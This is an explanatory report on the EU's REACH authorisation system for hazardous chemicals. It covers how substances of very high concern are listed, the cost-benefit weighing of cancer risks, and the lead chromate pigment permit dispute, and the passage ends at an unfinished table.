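# REACH authorisation of hazardous chemicals, the lead chromates judgment, and permits for dangerous AI capabilities

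## How the EU decides which hazardous chemicals need a permit, and who grants it

REACH is the European Union's main law on chemicals (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006). The name stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. The law applies to substances on their own, in mixtures such as paint, and in finished objects, which lawyers call articles. Manufacturers, importers and industrial users must ensure that the chemicals they make, sell or use do not harm health or the environment. The law rests on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious threat before scientists have settled how large it is. It also aims to promote competitiveness, innovation and the free circulation of chemicals within the internal market.

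REACH is named after four procedures. Under registration, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must file data on it. The relevant article is headed "No data, no market". Under evaluation, the authorities check those files. Restriction bans or limits a substance for everyone. Under authorisation, once a substance is on a list called Annex XIV, nobody may sell or use it after a set date without a time-limited permit for that particular use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, grants the permits, and the EU courts can annul them, as the General Court did in 2019 with a permit for two lead chromate pigments.

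The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), in Helsinki, runs the procedures but does not grant authorisations. Its Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) assesses dangers to health and the environment, and its Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) assesses costs, benefits and alternatives. Its Member State Committee considers which substances belong on the lists. National governments vote on the Commission's drafts in the REACH Committee, which is not part of the agency.

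The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would move the rules governing ECHA out of REACH and into a separate law. The member states' permanent representatives in Brussels endorsed this compromise text on 22 July 2026. Under it, each member state would nominate one member to RAC and one to SEAC, and could add up to three more candidates. The text would also amend REACH, but would leave the articles on authorisation, 55 to 66, unchanged.

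### Identifying a substance of very high concern

In chemicals law, hazard is the harm a substance can cause because of its nature. Risk is the likelihood and scale of harm in a particular use, and it depends on how much of the substance reaches people or the environment. Chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, is equally hazardous in a sealed automated line and in an open bath, but workers beside the open bath face a greater risk. Under REACH, authorities use hazard to decide which substances need a permit, and consider the risk of each use when deciding whether to grant one.

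Article 57 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation sets out the hazards that can make a chemical a substance of very high concern, or SVHC:

- It causes cancer, causes mutations in germ cells, or damages fertility or the unborn child, and falls into the EU's hazard category 1A (known effects in humans) or 1B (presumed effects).
- It is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, which means that it breaks down slowly, builds up in living things and harms them.
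- It is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, whether or not anyone has shown it to be toxic.
- Scientific evidence points to probable serious effects that give rise to an equivalent level of concern. Chemicals that disrupt the hormone system are the law's own example.

The equivalent-concern category is open-ended, and authorities apply it case by case. In December 2025 the Member State Committee agreed to identify the industrial chemical n-hexane on this ground, the first such case based on damage to the nervous system, as EU Transition Pathways reported in *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights*.

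Identification starts with a dossier, which any member state may write or the Commission may ask ECHA to write. ECHA publishes a notice and invites comments from all interested parties, while the other member states have 60 days to comment on whether the substance meets the criteria. If no comments come, ECHA adds the substance to the Candidate List, from which the Commission later selects substances for Annex XIV. If there are comments, ECHA has 15 days to refer the dossier to the Member State Committee, whose members then have 30 days to agree unanimously. If they don't, the Commission drafts a proposal within three months, and the member states vote on it in a committee. In the December 2025 round, the Member State Committee agreed on n-hexane, and a fluorinated bisphenol and its salts qualified without the committee's involvement.

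ECHA added both to the Candidate List on 4 February 2026, bringing it to 253 entries, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). The list covers more than 253 chemicals because some entries are whole groups, according to Recyclingportal's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List*. Candidate status creates duties to inform but does not ban a chemical. For example, suppliers have to update the safety data sheets they give their customers, according to *Two New Substances Added to European Chemicals Agency's Hazardous Chemicals List* (2026), a notice from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists.

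### From candidate to prohibition

Only some candidates move on to Annex XIV. Under Article 58, ECHA must normally give priority to substances that are persistent and bioaccumulative, that have "wide dispersive use" (many scattered sites or products), or that companies handle in high volumes. Dispersion and volume are rough measures of exposure, so ECHA considers something like risk at this stage, before anyone applies for a permit. The article also ties the number of listings to ECHA's capacity to handle the resulting applications in time, so a chemical's absence from Annex XIV may reflect the agency's workload and is not evidence that its uses are safe.

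Two of ECHA's assessments illustrate how it ranks candidates. For bis(2-ethylhexyl) tetrabromophthalate, a flame retardant that is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, ECHA noted a registered volume of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, then considered which uses, such as laboratory work, would be exempt from authorisation anyway. It also proposed melamine, an additive in polyurethane foams and fire-protective coatings, although court judgments bearing on its SVHC status were pending, because the identification stood for the time being.

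ECHA must recommend new substances for the Authorisation List (Annex XIV) at least every two years. It publishes a draft, takes comments for three months, particularly on uses that should be exempt, and receives an opinion from the Member State Committee. The Commission then decides which substances to add, as ECHA explains in *Recommendation for inclusion in the Authorisation List*. The thirteenth draft, which was open for comment until 2 May 2026, includes a chemical that hardens inks and coatings under ultraviolet light and is toxic for reproduction, according to EcoMundo's *ECHA opens public consultation on its 13th draft recommendation*. The process can take years. ECHA's *Recommendations for inclusion in the Authorisation List* (2022) lists a substance that went out to consultation in March 2017 and entered Annex XIV in February 2020.

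Annex XIV is a much shorter list. *ECHA Recommended Adding Four Substances in Annex XIV to EU REACH Regulation*, from the testing company Intertek, and *List of substances subject to authorization*, from the consultancy EcoMundo, both give undated counts of 59 entries.

Each entry names the substance and the hazardous property for which it was listed. An applicant has to account only for risks that arise from that property. The entry also sets a sunset date and a latest application date, which falls at least 18 months earlier. From the sunset date, selling or using the substance without an authorisation is illegal unless an exemption applies. A company that applies by the latest application date may continue after the sunset date until the Commission decides, however long that takes. A company that applies late has to stop at the sunset date and wait for the decision.

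The prohibition covers sale and use, and DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, notes that manufacturing an SVHC needs no authorisation. Scientific research is exempt, as are uses in pesticides, biocides, motor fuels, medicines and food, and many intermediates, which are chemicals consumed in making other chemicals. Cosmetics and food packaging are exempt where the substance is on the list only for its dangers to human health. Mixtures that contain very little of a substance are also exempt; for persistent and bioaccumulative substances the cut-off is 0.1% by weight. The Commission can exempt further uses in a substance's Annex XIV entry if other EU legislation already sets minimum requirements that properly control the risk.

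### What an applicant has to show

There are two routes to a permit, and the properties of the substance largely decide which one is open.

The adequate control route, in Article 60(2), covers uses in which exposure stays within safe limits. If the applicant's chemical safety report documents this and the Commission accepts it after considering RAC's opinion, the Commission must grant the authorisation. Applicants cannot use this route for carcinogens, mutagens, reproductive toxicants or equivalent-concern substances if scientists cannot determine a threshold, a level of exposure below which they expect no harm. Applicants also cannot use it for any persistent and bioaccumulative substance.

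Everyone else needs the socio-economic route in Article 60(4). The Commission may grant a permit on this route only if the socio-economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk to health or the environment and no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. Both conditions have to hold. Before deciding, the Commission must consider four matters, together with the opinions of RAC and SEAC:

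1. the risk from the uses, including whether the proposed protective measures are appropriate and effective;
2. the benefits of the use and the consequences of a refusal, as the applicant or other interested parties have demonstrated them;
3. the applicant's analysis of alternatives, any substitution plan, and whatever third parties have submitted about alternatives;
4. the available information on the health and environmental risks of the alternatives themselves.

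To decide whether an alternative is suitable, the Commission considers whether switching to it would reduce overall risk and whether it is technically and economically feasible for the applicant. The risk criterion guards against replacing one dangerous chemical with another.

Every application must include an analysis of alternatives, whichever route the company takes, and a chemical safety report unless the company already filed one at registration. If the analysis finds that a suitable alternative is available, the company must add a substitution plan with a timetable for its proposed actions. A socio-economic analysis is formally optional, but an applicant on the socio-economic route would struggle to demonstrate benefits without one. ECHA had to revise its advice on "suitable alternatives available" and on substitution plans after two General Court judgments, one of them the lead chromates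 ruling, and the current *Guidance on Authorisation Applications* includes those changes.

### The path of an application

A company may notify ECHA in advance that it intends to apply, and may ask for an information session by teleconference. It then submits the application to ECHA with a fee. ECHA publishes broad information on the uses applied for and sets a deadline for outsiders to submit information on alternatives. Makers of rival products can respond by arguing that a substitute already works.

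RAC and SEAC first check that the application is complete and can jointly ask the applicant for missing information. SEAC can also require the applicant to provide more information on alternatives, or request it from third parties. RAC's opinion covers the risk and the protective measures, while SEAC's covers the socio-economic factors and the availability, suitability and technical feasibility of alternatives. The applicant can comment on both draft opinions before the committees adopt their final ones.

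| Step | Who acts | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application and fee | Company | Latest application date, at least 18 months before the sunset date, if use is to continue without a break |
| Public consultation on alternatives | Third parties | A date that ECHA sets |
| Draft opinions | RAC and SEAC | 10 months from receipt of the application; 5 months if the company relies on the file behind an existing authorisation |
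| Comments on the drafts | Company | 1 month to announce comments and 2 months to send them, both from receipt of the drafts |
| Final opinions | RAC and SEAC | 2 months from receipt of the comments |
| Forwarding of the opinions | ECHA | 15 days |
| Draft decision | Commission | 3 months from receipt of the opinions |
| Vote | Member states in the REACH Committee | None in Article 64 |
| Final decision | Commission | None in Article 64 |

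If an applicant uses the full time for comments, these periods add up to between 17 and 18 months, and the REACH Committee still has to vote after that. The latest application date must be at least 18 months before the sunset date, so the decision can easily come after the sunset date even if everyone meets every deadline. Applicants therefore need the right to continue the use in the meantime. Because of that right, delay does little harm to those who applied on time.

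The committees' opinions are advisory. The Commission drafts the decision, the member states vote on it by qualified majority (a rule that counts population as well as the number of states), and the Commission adopts the final decision. A permit names its holder, the substance, the authorised uses, the conditions, any monitoring arrangements and the review period. The Commission publishes a summary with its reasons in the EU's Official Journal. One summary records a permit dated 20 February 2026 for the Italian company Artech to use chromium trioxide (European Commission, 2026). The Commission can also grant an authorisation only in part, as it did in a decision whose summary was published that same month (European Commission, 2026).

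Whatever the permit's conditions, the holder must also reduce exposure to as low a level as is technically and practically possible. A customer may use the substance under its supplier's authorisation if it keeps to the conditions, so a single application can cover many workplaces. The customer must notify ECHA within three months of the first delivery.

The Commission sets the length of the review period case by case. A permit holder who wants to continue the use must submit a review report, with an updated analysis of alternatives, at least 18 months before the period ends. If the analysis shows that a suitable alternative has become available, the holder must also submit a substitution plan. If the holder reports in time, the permit stays valid after the review period ends, until the Commission amends or withdraws it.

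The Commission can also review a permit early if changed circumstances affect the risk or the socio-economic impact, or if new information on possible substitutes appears. It may suspend the permit during the review if there is a serious and immediate risk. Any withdrawal or suspension must be proportionate.

### Three aims that can conflict

Under Article 55, the authorisation system aims to keep the internal market working well, properly control the risks from SVHCs, and gradually replace these substances with suitable alternatives wherever this is economically and technically viable.

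The difference between controlling a chemical's risks and replacing it is clearest in the two routes to a permit. Suppose a factory encloses its process so well that exposure stays below the threshold, while a safer substitute is already on sale. On the adequate control route, the Commission must still grant the permit, though the company must submit a substitution plan. On the socio-economic route, the Commission cannot grant a permit if a suitable alternative exists, however small the remaining risk. Spending on containment can also discourage replacement, because a company that has just paid for new ventilation has a reason to keep using the old chemical until it has recovered the investment.

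Authorisation can both serve and undermine REACH's market aim. A single EU list with common dates spares companies from having to follow different national bans. But a permit lets its holder keep using a familiar and perhaps cheaper substance while a competitor that has already switched bears the cost. Refusing a permit can also distort competition, because companies need authorisation only to sell or use the substance in the EU. A foreign manufacturer can use it abroad and export the finished article to Europe without a permit, competing with the European firm that the Commission turned down.

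The law does not rank the three aims. It addresses part of the conflict between them with the word "viable", so someone has to decide in each case how much expense or lost performance a company should accept before an alternative stops being viable. Most of the serious disputes over authorisation have been about that judgment and the quality of the evidence behind it.

### Restriction, where the authorities make the case

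A restriction under REACH is a full or partial ban, which the Commission writes into Annex XVII along with any exceptions. It binds every company in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, and nobody applies for a permit under it. Authorities must show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk, and its use remains lawful until they do.

Octocrylene, an ultraviolet filter common in sun cream, is a current case. It is very toxic to aquatic life and enters the water when people bathe or shower. France proposed restricting it in cosmetics in July 2025, and a public consultation ran from 24 September 2025 to 24 March 2026. *Oktokrilen* (Norwegian Environment Agency, 2026) reports that RAC and SEAC both supported the proposal and that ECHA has sent their recommendations to the Commission. The Commission may now propose a restriction, which would go to the REACH Committee and then to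 the European Parliament and the Council for scrutiny. More than a year after the French proposal, no sun cream manufacturer has had to justify its use of octocrylene in order to keep selling.

For a substance on Annex XIV, the positions are partly reversed. Authorities still have to establish the hazard before listing the substance, and that can be contentious, as melamine shows. But after the sunset date, use is illegal by default, and a company that wants to continue has to produce the evidence for its own case. Authorisation is also narrower in scope than restriction, which has to deal with every user of a substance together, including users the authorities know little about. An authorisation concerns stated uses by a named holder, who generally knows more about the process than any regulator.

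Authorisation and restriction constrain each other. Once a substance is on Annex XIV, authorities may not impose new restrictions on its use for the hazards in its entry. They may still restrict its presence in articles, which lets them deal with imported goods. The Commission cannot use a permit to relax an existing restriction. If EU law already prohibits every use of a substance, it does not belong on Annex XIV, because there is no use left to authorise.

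## Weighing the benefits of a hazardous use against the harm to health

On the socio-economic route, an applicant's main evidence that the benefits outweigh the risk is a socio-economic analysis, a cost-benefit study that compares what would happen with and without a permit. Where possible, the applicant expresses the benefits and the harm in euros a year so that SEAC can compare, for example, the cost of closing a plating line with the cost of the cancers the line would probably cause.

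Applicants have a lot of freedom in how they do this. They are responsible for the scope and level of detail, according to REACH Online's *Annex XVI*, which reproduces the relevant part of the law. SEAC's members test applicants' assumptions using ECHA's *Checklist for evaluating socio-economic analysis in applications for authorisation* (2016), which is explicitly "not a firm guideline".

### What a refusal would cost

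In the continued-use scenario, the company gets its permit and keeps using the chemical, and its workers remain exposed. In the non-use scenario, the Commission refuses the permit, and the company might adopt the best available alternative, stop the production line, move it outside the EU or close altogether. Dubourg (2012), in *An introduction to socio-economic analysis in the REACH authorisation process*, notes that the analysis also helps a company decide whether to apply.

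The benefit of a permit is the cost that society avoids because the company can keep using the chemical. This cost includes lost profit, the expense of closing or relocating, and unemployment while workers look for new jobs. Without the permit, customers may also have to pay more or accept a worse product.

Turnover is not a measure of this benefit, though ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), a review of applications up to 2020, found that applicants often used it as one. If a plating company has sales of €50 million and profits of €5 million, it spends most of the other €45 million on labour, metal and electricity that other businesses could use.

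The estimated benefit of a use depends heavily on which non-use scenario the applicant chooses. If a workable alternative exists, the company would presumably switch to it, and a refusal would cost only the extra expense of switching. An applicant that predicts closure is therefore also claiming that it has no affordable alternative.

### From exposure to expected deaths

To estimate the harm, the applicant needs a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of a chemical people take in to their chance of falling ill. ECHA's *Application for Authorisation* (2013) sets out the reference curve that RAC agreed on in December 2013 for hexavalent chromium, the carcinogenic form of the metal found in chromium trioxide. The curve is not legally binding, but applicants can use it to see in advance how RAC is likely to judge their risk estimates.

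RAC started from studies of lung cancer among chromate workers in Baltimore and Painesville. Workers who breathed 12.5 micrograms of hexavalent chromium per cubic metre of air for 40 years had about twice the usual risk of dying from lung cancer. The usual risk is roughly 5%, so the extra risk is:

0.05 × (2 − 1) = 0.05, or 50 deaths per 1,000 workers.

RAC then drew a straight line from that point down to zero. At 1 microgram, the line gives 4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a 40-year working life, and at 0.5 micrograms it gives 2.

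The straight line is a cautious assumption, which RAC acknowledged might overestimate the risk at low doses, because some evidence suggests that the risk falls faster than the dose. But RAC could not rule out that the chemical causes cancer by damaging DNA directly, so it did not assume that any level was safe. The estimate also depends on which workers are studied. One analysis of the Painesville workers alone gave about 2 deaths per 1,000 for 45 years of exposure at 1 microgram, while the Baltimore data gave a figure 2.5 to 3 times higher.

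People who live near a factory breathe its emissions day and night. RAC estimates 29 extra deaths per 1,000 of these residents at 1 microgram over 70 years, although the concentration is normally far lower outside a factory than inside.

### Putting a price on cancer

Economists value a death by asking how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. In an example from a presentation published by ECHA, if each person would pay €500 to cut their risk by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 people would together pay €5 million to prevent one expected death. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is not the price of any particular person's life.

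ECHA's *Reference willingness-to-pay values for monetising chemicals health impacts* (2023) contains SEAC's current figures, in 2024 prices. A premature death is valued at €4.7 million (lower value) or €6.6 million (higher value), and the suffering caused by a cancer at another €540,000. These figures come from an online survey of about 3,400 adults in the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in spring 2014. Respondents chose whether to pay for a lower chance of developing cancer or a better chance of surviving it. Applicants have to add the costs of medical treatment and lost work separately.

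SEAC acknowledges that such values are hard to establish but considers the reference values the best available. An applicant can use other values if it explains why they are more appropriate and also shows the result with the reference values. Better data may come from an OECD project. The European association of environmental economists, which sends observers to SEAC, reports that new survey results on non-fatal cancer and other conditions are becoming available through the project (EAERE, 2026).

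Finally, analysts discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they occur. ECHA used a rate of 4% a year in its 2021 review. Discounting makes little difference when the benefits and harms occur in the same years, but cancer can take decades to develop. At 4%, a death 20 years from now counts for less than half as much as a death today.

### A hypothetical plating company

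Suppose a company whose 500 workers breathe an average of 0.5 micrograms of hexavalent chromium per cubic metre applies for a 12-year permit. RAC's curve gives 2 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over 40 years, or 1 among 500. Twelve years is 30% of that time, so the permit would lead to 0.3 expected deaths, or 0.025 a year.

With the higher reference value plus the figure for suffering, each fatal cancer costs €7.14 million, so the yearly harm is 0.025 × €7.14 million, or about €179,000. With the lower value it is €131,000. Both figures leave out treatment costs and patients who survive. An equal number of survivors would add only about €13,500 a year. Harm to neighbours could add more than this, since 10,000 people breathing 0.001 micrograms would add about 0.05 deaths over the 12 years, a sixth of the deaths among the workers.

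Now suppose the company would close its plating lines if the Commission refused. It would lose €6 million a year in profit. Closure and unemployment would add a one-time cost of €24 million, or €2 million a year when spread evenly over the term of the permit. The total benefit of the permit is then €8 million a year, or €16,000 per exposed worker.

The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Every row uses the higher value for a death and no discounting, which makes it harder for the applicant to pass.

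| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Yearly harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | €8 million | €0.18 million | 45:1 |
| Only two years of lost profit count | €3 million | €0.18 million | 17:1 |
| Exposure is at the EU workplace limit of 5 micrograms | €8 million | €1.79 million | 4.5:1 |
| Both of these changes | €3 million | €1.79 million | 1.7:1 |
| The company could switch to an alternative for €1 million a year | €1 million | €0.18 million | 5.6:1 |

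The applicant passes the comparison of benefits and harm in every case, even when the calculation assumes workers are exposed at the legal limit and leaves out most of the lost profit. A death would have to be valued at about €320 million to reverse the base-case result.

The last row shows why the separate condition on alternatives matters. A company that could replace its carcinogen for €1 million a year would still pass the cost-benefit test, because the expected deaths are valued at less than the cost of switching. It would fail only if switching cost less than about €179,000 a year. But if the Commission decided that the company could afford the €1 million switch and that the alternative was otherwise suitable, it would have to refuse the permit even though the company had passed the cost-benefit test.

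### The ratios in real opinions

In its 2021 review, ECHA compared the benefits and health risks of 109 uses, taking the lowest plausible benefits and the highest plausible risks from its committees' opinions.

| Substance | Yearly benefit (€ million) | Yearly health risk (€ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexavalent chromium compounds | 8,320 | 462 | 18:1 |
| Trichloroethylene, a solvent | 68.3 | 2.4 | 29:1 |
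| Lead chromates | 126.2 | 0.2 | 633:1 |
| 1,2-Dichloroethane, a solvent | 89 | 0.03 | 3,487:1 |
| MOCA, an industrial chemical | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4:1 |
| All 109 uses | 8,695 | 470 | 19:1 |

The health figure corresponds to about 124 deaths a year at €3.8 million each, the median value in the opinions. At today's value of €6.6 million per death, the overall ratio of benefits to harm would fall to about 11:1 if the benefits stayed at their old prices.

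Two later opinions show the same pattern in individual factories. The applicant in ECHA's *Opinion on an Application for Authorisation for Chromium trioxide* (2022) was Betz-Chrom, a German plating company with 27 directly exposed workers. The committees expected about 0.055 cancer cases and valued the risk at €9,000 to €15,000 a year. A refusal would have cost €0.8 million to €1.8 million a year, at least 50 times as much.

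The other company, Liberty Galati, makes tinplate for food cans in Liège. ECHA's *Draft Final Opinion on an Application for Authorisation* (2023) records that SEAC put the cost of refusal at up to €23 million a year and the health risk at up to €10,000. SEAC also had information that feasible alternatives existed elsewhere in the EU, though not for this applicant, and RAC could not tell whether they were safer. The cost-benefit test gave a ratio of about 2,300:1, which did not help decide whether the industry still needed the chemical.

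These figures support the claim that the balance almost always favours the applicant, at least for carcinogens, and that regulators have to rely mainly on the condition on alternatives to screen out applications. But the ratios cover only companies that chose to apply. According to ECHA's survey of applicants, an application costs about €200,000 per use, so a company that gains little from a substance is likely to give it up. By the end of 2020, ECHA had received no applications for 15 of the 43 substances whose latest application date had passed. The cost of applying and the prospect of having to justify the use may have kept many weak cases from reaching SEAC.

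### When nobody can price the harm

For some substances, scientists cannot predict how much damage a given amount will do. Octylphenol and nonylphenol ethoxylates, which laboratories use in diagnostic kits, break down into chemicals that disrupt the hormones of fish. RAC could not establish a safe concentration in water, so RAC and SEAC agreed to use emissions as a proxy for risk.

The analyst divides the yearly benefit of the use by the yearly emissions. For the two groups of chemicals together, ECHA counted benefits of at least €6.1 billion and emissions of about 10,500 kilograms, or roughly €600,000 per kilogram. A refusal would therefore cost society about €600,000 for each kilogram of emissions it prevented. In break-even reasoning, the decision-maker then asks whether a kilogram could plausibly do more damage than that. This still requires judgment, but it may be easier than estimating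 the damage.

Coal tar pitch, at the other end of the scale, contains persistent and toxic compounds, and the benefits of its authorised uses came to about €14 per kilogram emitted. In past decisions on persistent chemicals, authorities have usually accepted measures that cost less than €1,000 per kilogram of use or emissions avoided, and have tended to reject those above €50,000. By that rough standard, stopping emissions of coal tar pitch would be cheap. SEAC declined to recommend a review period for one of its uses, in clay targets for sports shooting, because suitable alternatives were readily available.

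Emissions can be a poor measure of harm if a chemical lasts a long time. RIVM's *Socio-economic analysis of PBT/vPvB substances* (2019), a presentation from the Dutch public health institute, argues that damage comes from the stock that builds up in the environment, so analysts should calculate the cost per kilogram of stock avoided. Suppose two factories each emit 100 kilograms a year. If the first factory's chemical barely breaks down, its stock will reach nearly 1,200 kilograms after 12 years. If half of the second factory's chemical disappears each year, its stock will never exceed 200 kilograms. The cost per kilogram of emissions avoided could be the same for both, although the first factory leaves about six times as much in the environment after 12 years.

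SEAC agreed on an updated approach to persistent substances in June 2023, according to the regulatory news service Chemycal, but EAERE (2025) still listed the discount rate, the time horizon and differences in how much damage substances can do as open problems. At a discount rate of 4% a year, €1 million of damage a century from now counts as about €20,000 today, so an analyst who discounts in the usual way will give little weight to the long-term harm that put the substance on the list.

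### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious objection is that applicants write the analysis themselves. The Swedish environmental group ChemSec found that applicants had overestimated the benefits in 75% of cases, and its critique *Lost at SEA* (2019) calls for a political discussion of how the EU uses these studies. ECHA largely agrees about the bias, noting in its review that applicants typically stressed whatever favoured a permit and ignored or misrepresented the rest. For carcinogens, SEAC cut applicants' benefit estimates from €41.4 billion to €8.7 billion a year, while the committees raised the estimated number of deaths from 112 to 124.

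SEAC's scrutiny is therefore substantial, and the 19:1 ratio already includes these cuts. About 95% of the remaining benefits would have to be overstatement to change the overall result. However, SEAC noted that applicants had probably left out some effects but did not calculate them, and ECHA warns against treating the benefits as conclusively established.

Applicants tend to leave out the effect on rivals' profits. If a plating company closes, some of its customers will go to competitors, including those that sell a safer process. The competitors' gains offset part of the applicant's loss, so society loses less than the company does. In the hypothetical case, if rivals picked up 80% of the lost profit, the benefit would fall from €8 million to €3.2 million a year. The company would still pass easily, but leaving out rivals' gains could change the result in a close case. It also hides how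 a refusal would benefit firms that have invested in substitutes. In December 2020, SEAC discussed a method for assessing such changes in profit and asked ECHA's staff to develop it further, according to Chemycal.

Some critics want to drop the balance in its present form. *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation*, by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, argues that SEAC's tools favour business as usual, and proposes considering the effects on society as part of the analysis of alternatives. That would fit the evidence that the balance screens out few applications. But the method does not always favour industry. SEAC also assesses restrictions, and ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions* estimates that their benefits to society are at least four times their costs. Authorities choose which restrictions to propose and companies choose which permits to apply for, so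 each is likely to pick cases that the estimates will support.

The hardest criticism to answer is that these calculations are unfair. The harm grows with the number of people exposed, while the benefit depends mainly on the company's profits, so a profitable use that endangers a few people will nearly always pass. ChemSec points out that the people who benefit are not the ones at risk. Even many deaths may not outweigh the benefit. ChemSec cites a case of decorative chrome plating with about 11 cancer deaths a year. At SEAC's current higher values, preventing those deaths would be valued at about €79 million a year, which the profits of a large industry could exceed.

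A better estimate of the benefits would not solve this problem, because cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who they fall on. When the European Parliament raised similar concerns, ECHA replied in 2016 that the analysis supports decision-making and does not replace it. In practice, individual workers have to rely on other protections, such as the permit's conditions and the EU workplace limit. Up to 2020, the committees recommended extra conditions or monitoring for about half of the uses they assessed. The workplace limit for hexavalent chromium fell from 10 to 5 micrograms in January 2025, after data from permit applications showed that almost all applicants were already well below 5. On RAC's curve, someone exposed at the new limit for 40 years of work still has an extra 2% chance of dying from lung cancer.

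## The lead chromate permit and why the courts annulled it

Lead chromates easily passed the comparison of benefits and harm. The dispute was over the socio-economic route's other condition, that no suitable alternative exists. It led each level of the EU courts to rule for the first time on the legality of a REACH authorisation. The judges had to decide what the Commission should do when it can't tell whether an alternative exists.

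### An application for six broad uses

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments that contain lead and hexavalent chromium. Manufacturers used them in plastic and in paint for bridges, machinery and road markings. Both pigments can cause cancer and harm reproduction. They became SVHCs in 2010, and the Commission added them to Annex XIV in February 2012 with a sunset date of 21 May 2015.

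DCC Maastricht, the Dutch representative of a Canadian company, applied for an authorisation on 19 November 2013. This was 18 months and two days before the sunset date, so DCC could keep selling the pigments until the Commission decided.

The application covered six uses of each pigment, none of them by consumers. Some customers would mix the powder into solvent-based paint or into premixes for plastic. Others would use these products to paint metal, colour plastic or mark roads. DCC gave examples of articles it thought needed the pigments, including car boot covers, warning signs, petrochemical pipes, cranes, farm machinery and steel bridges. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) records that the list was not exhaustive.

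Uses this broad are hard to assess. A pigment that keeps its colour on a warning sign may not survive the heat of plastic moulding, so a substitute could work for some products within a use but not others. DCC sold the pigments, so it also had to justify their use in products that other companies made.

In its analysis of alternatives, DCC compared the lead chromates with other pigments on shade, opacity, strength of colour, durability and resistance to heat, and concluded that every alternative failed on several counts. The closest match for the yellow was a bismuth vanadate, Pigment Yellow 184, which DCC considered the "least bad alternative". It was lighter and cost about six times as much. DCC argued that a deep yellow protects workers because it makes dangerous moving parts stand out against any background.

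ClientEarth and three other environmental groups quote DCC's analysis at length in their *Request for Internal Review of Commission Decision C(2016)5644* (2016). The groups objected that DCC had only recorded where other pigments were lighter or less durable than its own, and had never specified how deep a yellow or how durable a paint the job required. They also objected to its treatment of price. DCC predicted that demand would fall by 20% to 90% if customers had to pay for bismuth vanadate, which shows that the alternative is expensive, but a company can pay more for an ingredient and still make a profit.

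### What other companies told ECHA

In the public consultation, several companies reported that they had already stopped using lead chromates. AkzoNobel, a large paint manufacturer, had removed lead compounds from all its products by the end of 2011. It said customers had not resisted and it had lost no business as a result. The products it listed included petrochemical pipes, crane arms, farm machinery and steel bridges, all of which DCC had also given as examples.

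BASF, which sells competing pigments, wrote that most of its customers had either switched or worked out new recipes, so they had already paid for the change. DCC had stressed that no pigment was a one-for-one replacement for another. According to BASF, paint makers normally combine several pigments and could match a lead chromate the same way.

Product Markings, a smaller British supplier of road-marking materials, reported that it had gone six months without lead chromates and had no problems. The British Coatings Federation, whose members accounted for 95% of the country's coatings sales, said that many of them had replaced the pigments in industrial paints. It rejected the safety argument, saying that "the exact shade of paint is not that important".

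Sweden's chemicals regulator reported that Swedish law requires white road markings and that eight of ten state-run airports had used no substances on the Candidate List in 2013. It could not find the national rules that DCC said required bright yellow or red markings. DCC replied with a British defence specification that required yellow airfield paint to contain at least 27% lead chromate. ClientEarth could not find the document and suspected that it was out of date.

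DCC mainly replied that many hundreds of comments supported its application, mostly from small and medium-sized companies with specialised products. It argued that if most of BASF's customers had switched, then some had not and could not. ClientEarth estimated that only about 16 companies had sent the supporting comments. Six had given their names, and many of the anonymous comments used similar wording. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the anonymous companies sent as many comments each as the named ones did, but there were clearly fewer companies than comments.

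BASF and AkzoNobel could gain from a ban on a rival product, and the companies that supported DCC wanted to avoid the cost of switching. But AkzoNobel was describing products that it had already sold, and the Commission could have asked the buyers how the paint had performed. The evidence showed that DCC had applied for a permit covering much more than the specialised products it was now defending, and ClientEarth argued that DCC should have limited its application to those products. The evidence did not prove that every use of lead chromates had a substitute, and BASF itself had written only of most customers.

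### The committees' opinions and the vote

RAC and SEAC adopted their opinions on 11 December 2014. RAC could not determine a safe level of exposure for either the cancers or the reproductive harm, which ruled out the adequate control route. It considered the proposed protective measures appropriate and effective if workplaces applied them as described, and stressed the importance of respirators.

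SEAC agreed with DCC that the benefits outweighed the risks and that no alternative was technically and economically feasible for DCC's customers. It recommended a 12-year review period for four of the uses, partly because new pigments take a long time to develop and because it considered the health risks very low. It recommended seven years for the two uses that included road marking, where it acknowledged some uncertainty about DCC's claims.

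According to ClientEarth, SEAC summarised the objections and DCC's replies without assessing them, then wrote that it "tends to agree" with DCC on technical feasibility. SEAC also cited as support a merger case in which the Commission had treated bismuth vanadate and lead chromates as separate markets. That was weak evidence, because officials define markets in merger cases by considering whether buyers would switch products after a small price increase, whereas under REACH they consider whether another product can do the job. Two pigments could both work on a crane and still belong to separate markets because one costs six times as much.

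The application then went to the REACH Committee, where two member states and Norway reported that nobody used lead chromates for yellow road markings on their territory. One of the two member states had banned the practice 20 years earlier. Even so, 23 member states voted for the Commission's draft permit, three voted against and two abstained. Sweden and Denmark were among those against, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.34* (2021), a summary of the case. The Commission granted the permit on 7 September 2016, 20 months after receiving the committees' opinions.

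### A permit that left the question open

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016 granting an authorisation* (2016) listed all six uses of both pigments. In its reasons, the Commission repeated SEAC's conclusion that there were no suitable alternatives, but it also mentioned three times "difficulties in fully ascertaining" that there were none for the whole range of uses. It therefore shortened the review periods, which it counted from the sunset date.

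| Use | Review period SEAC recommended | Review period in the permit | End of period |
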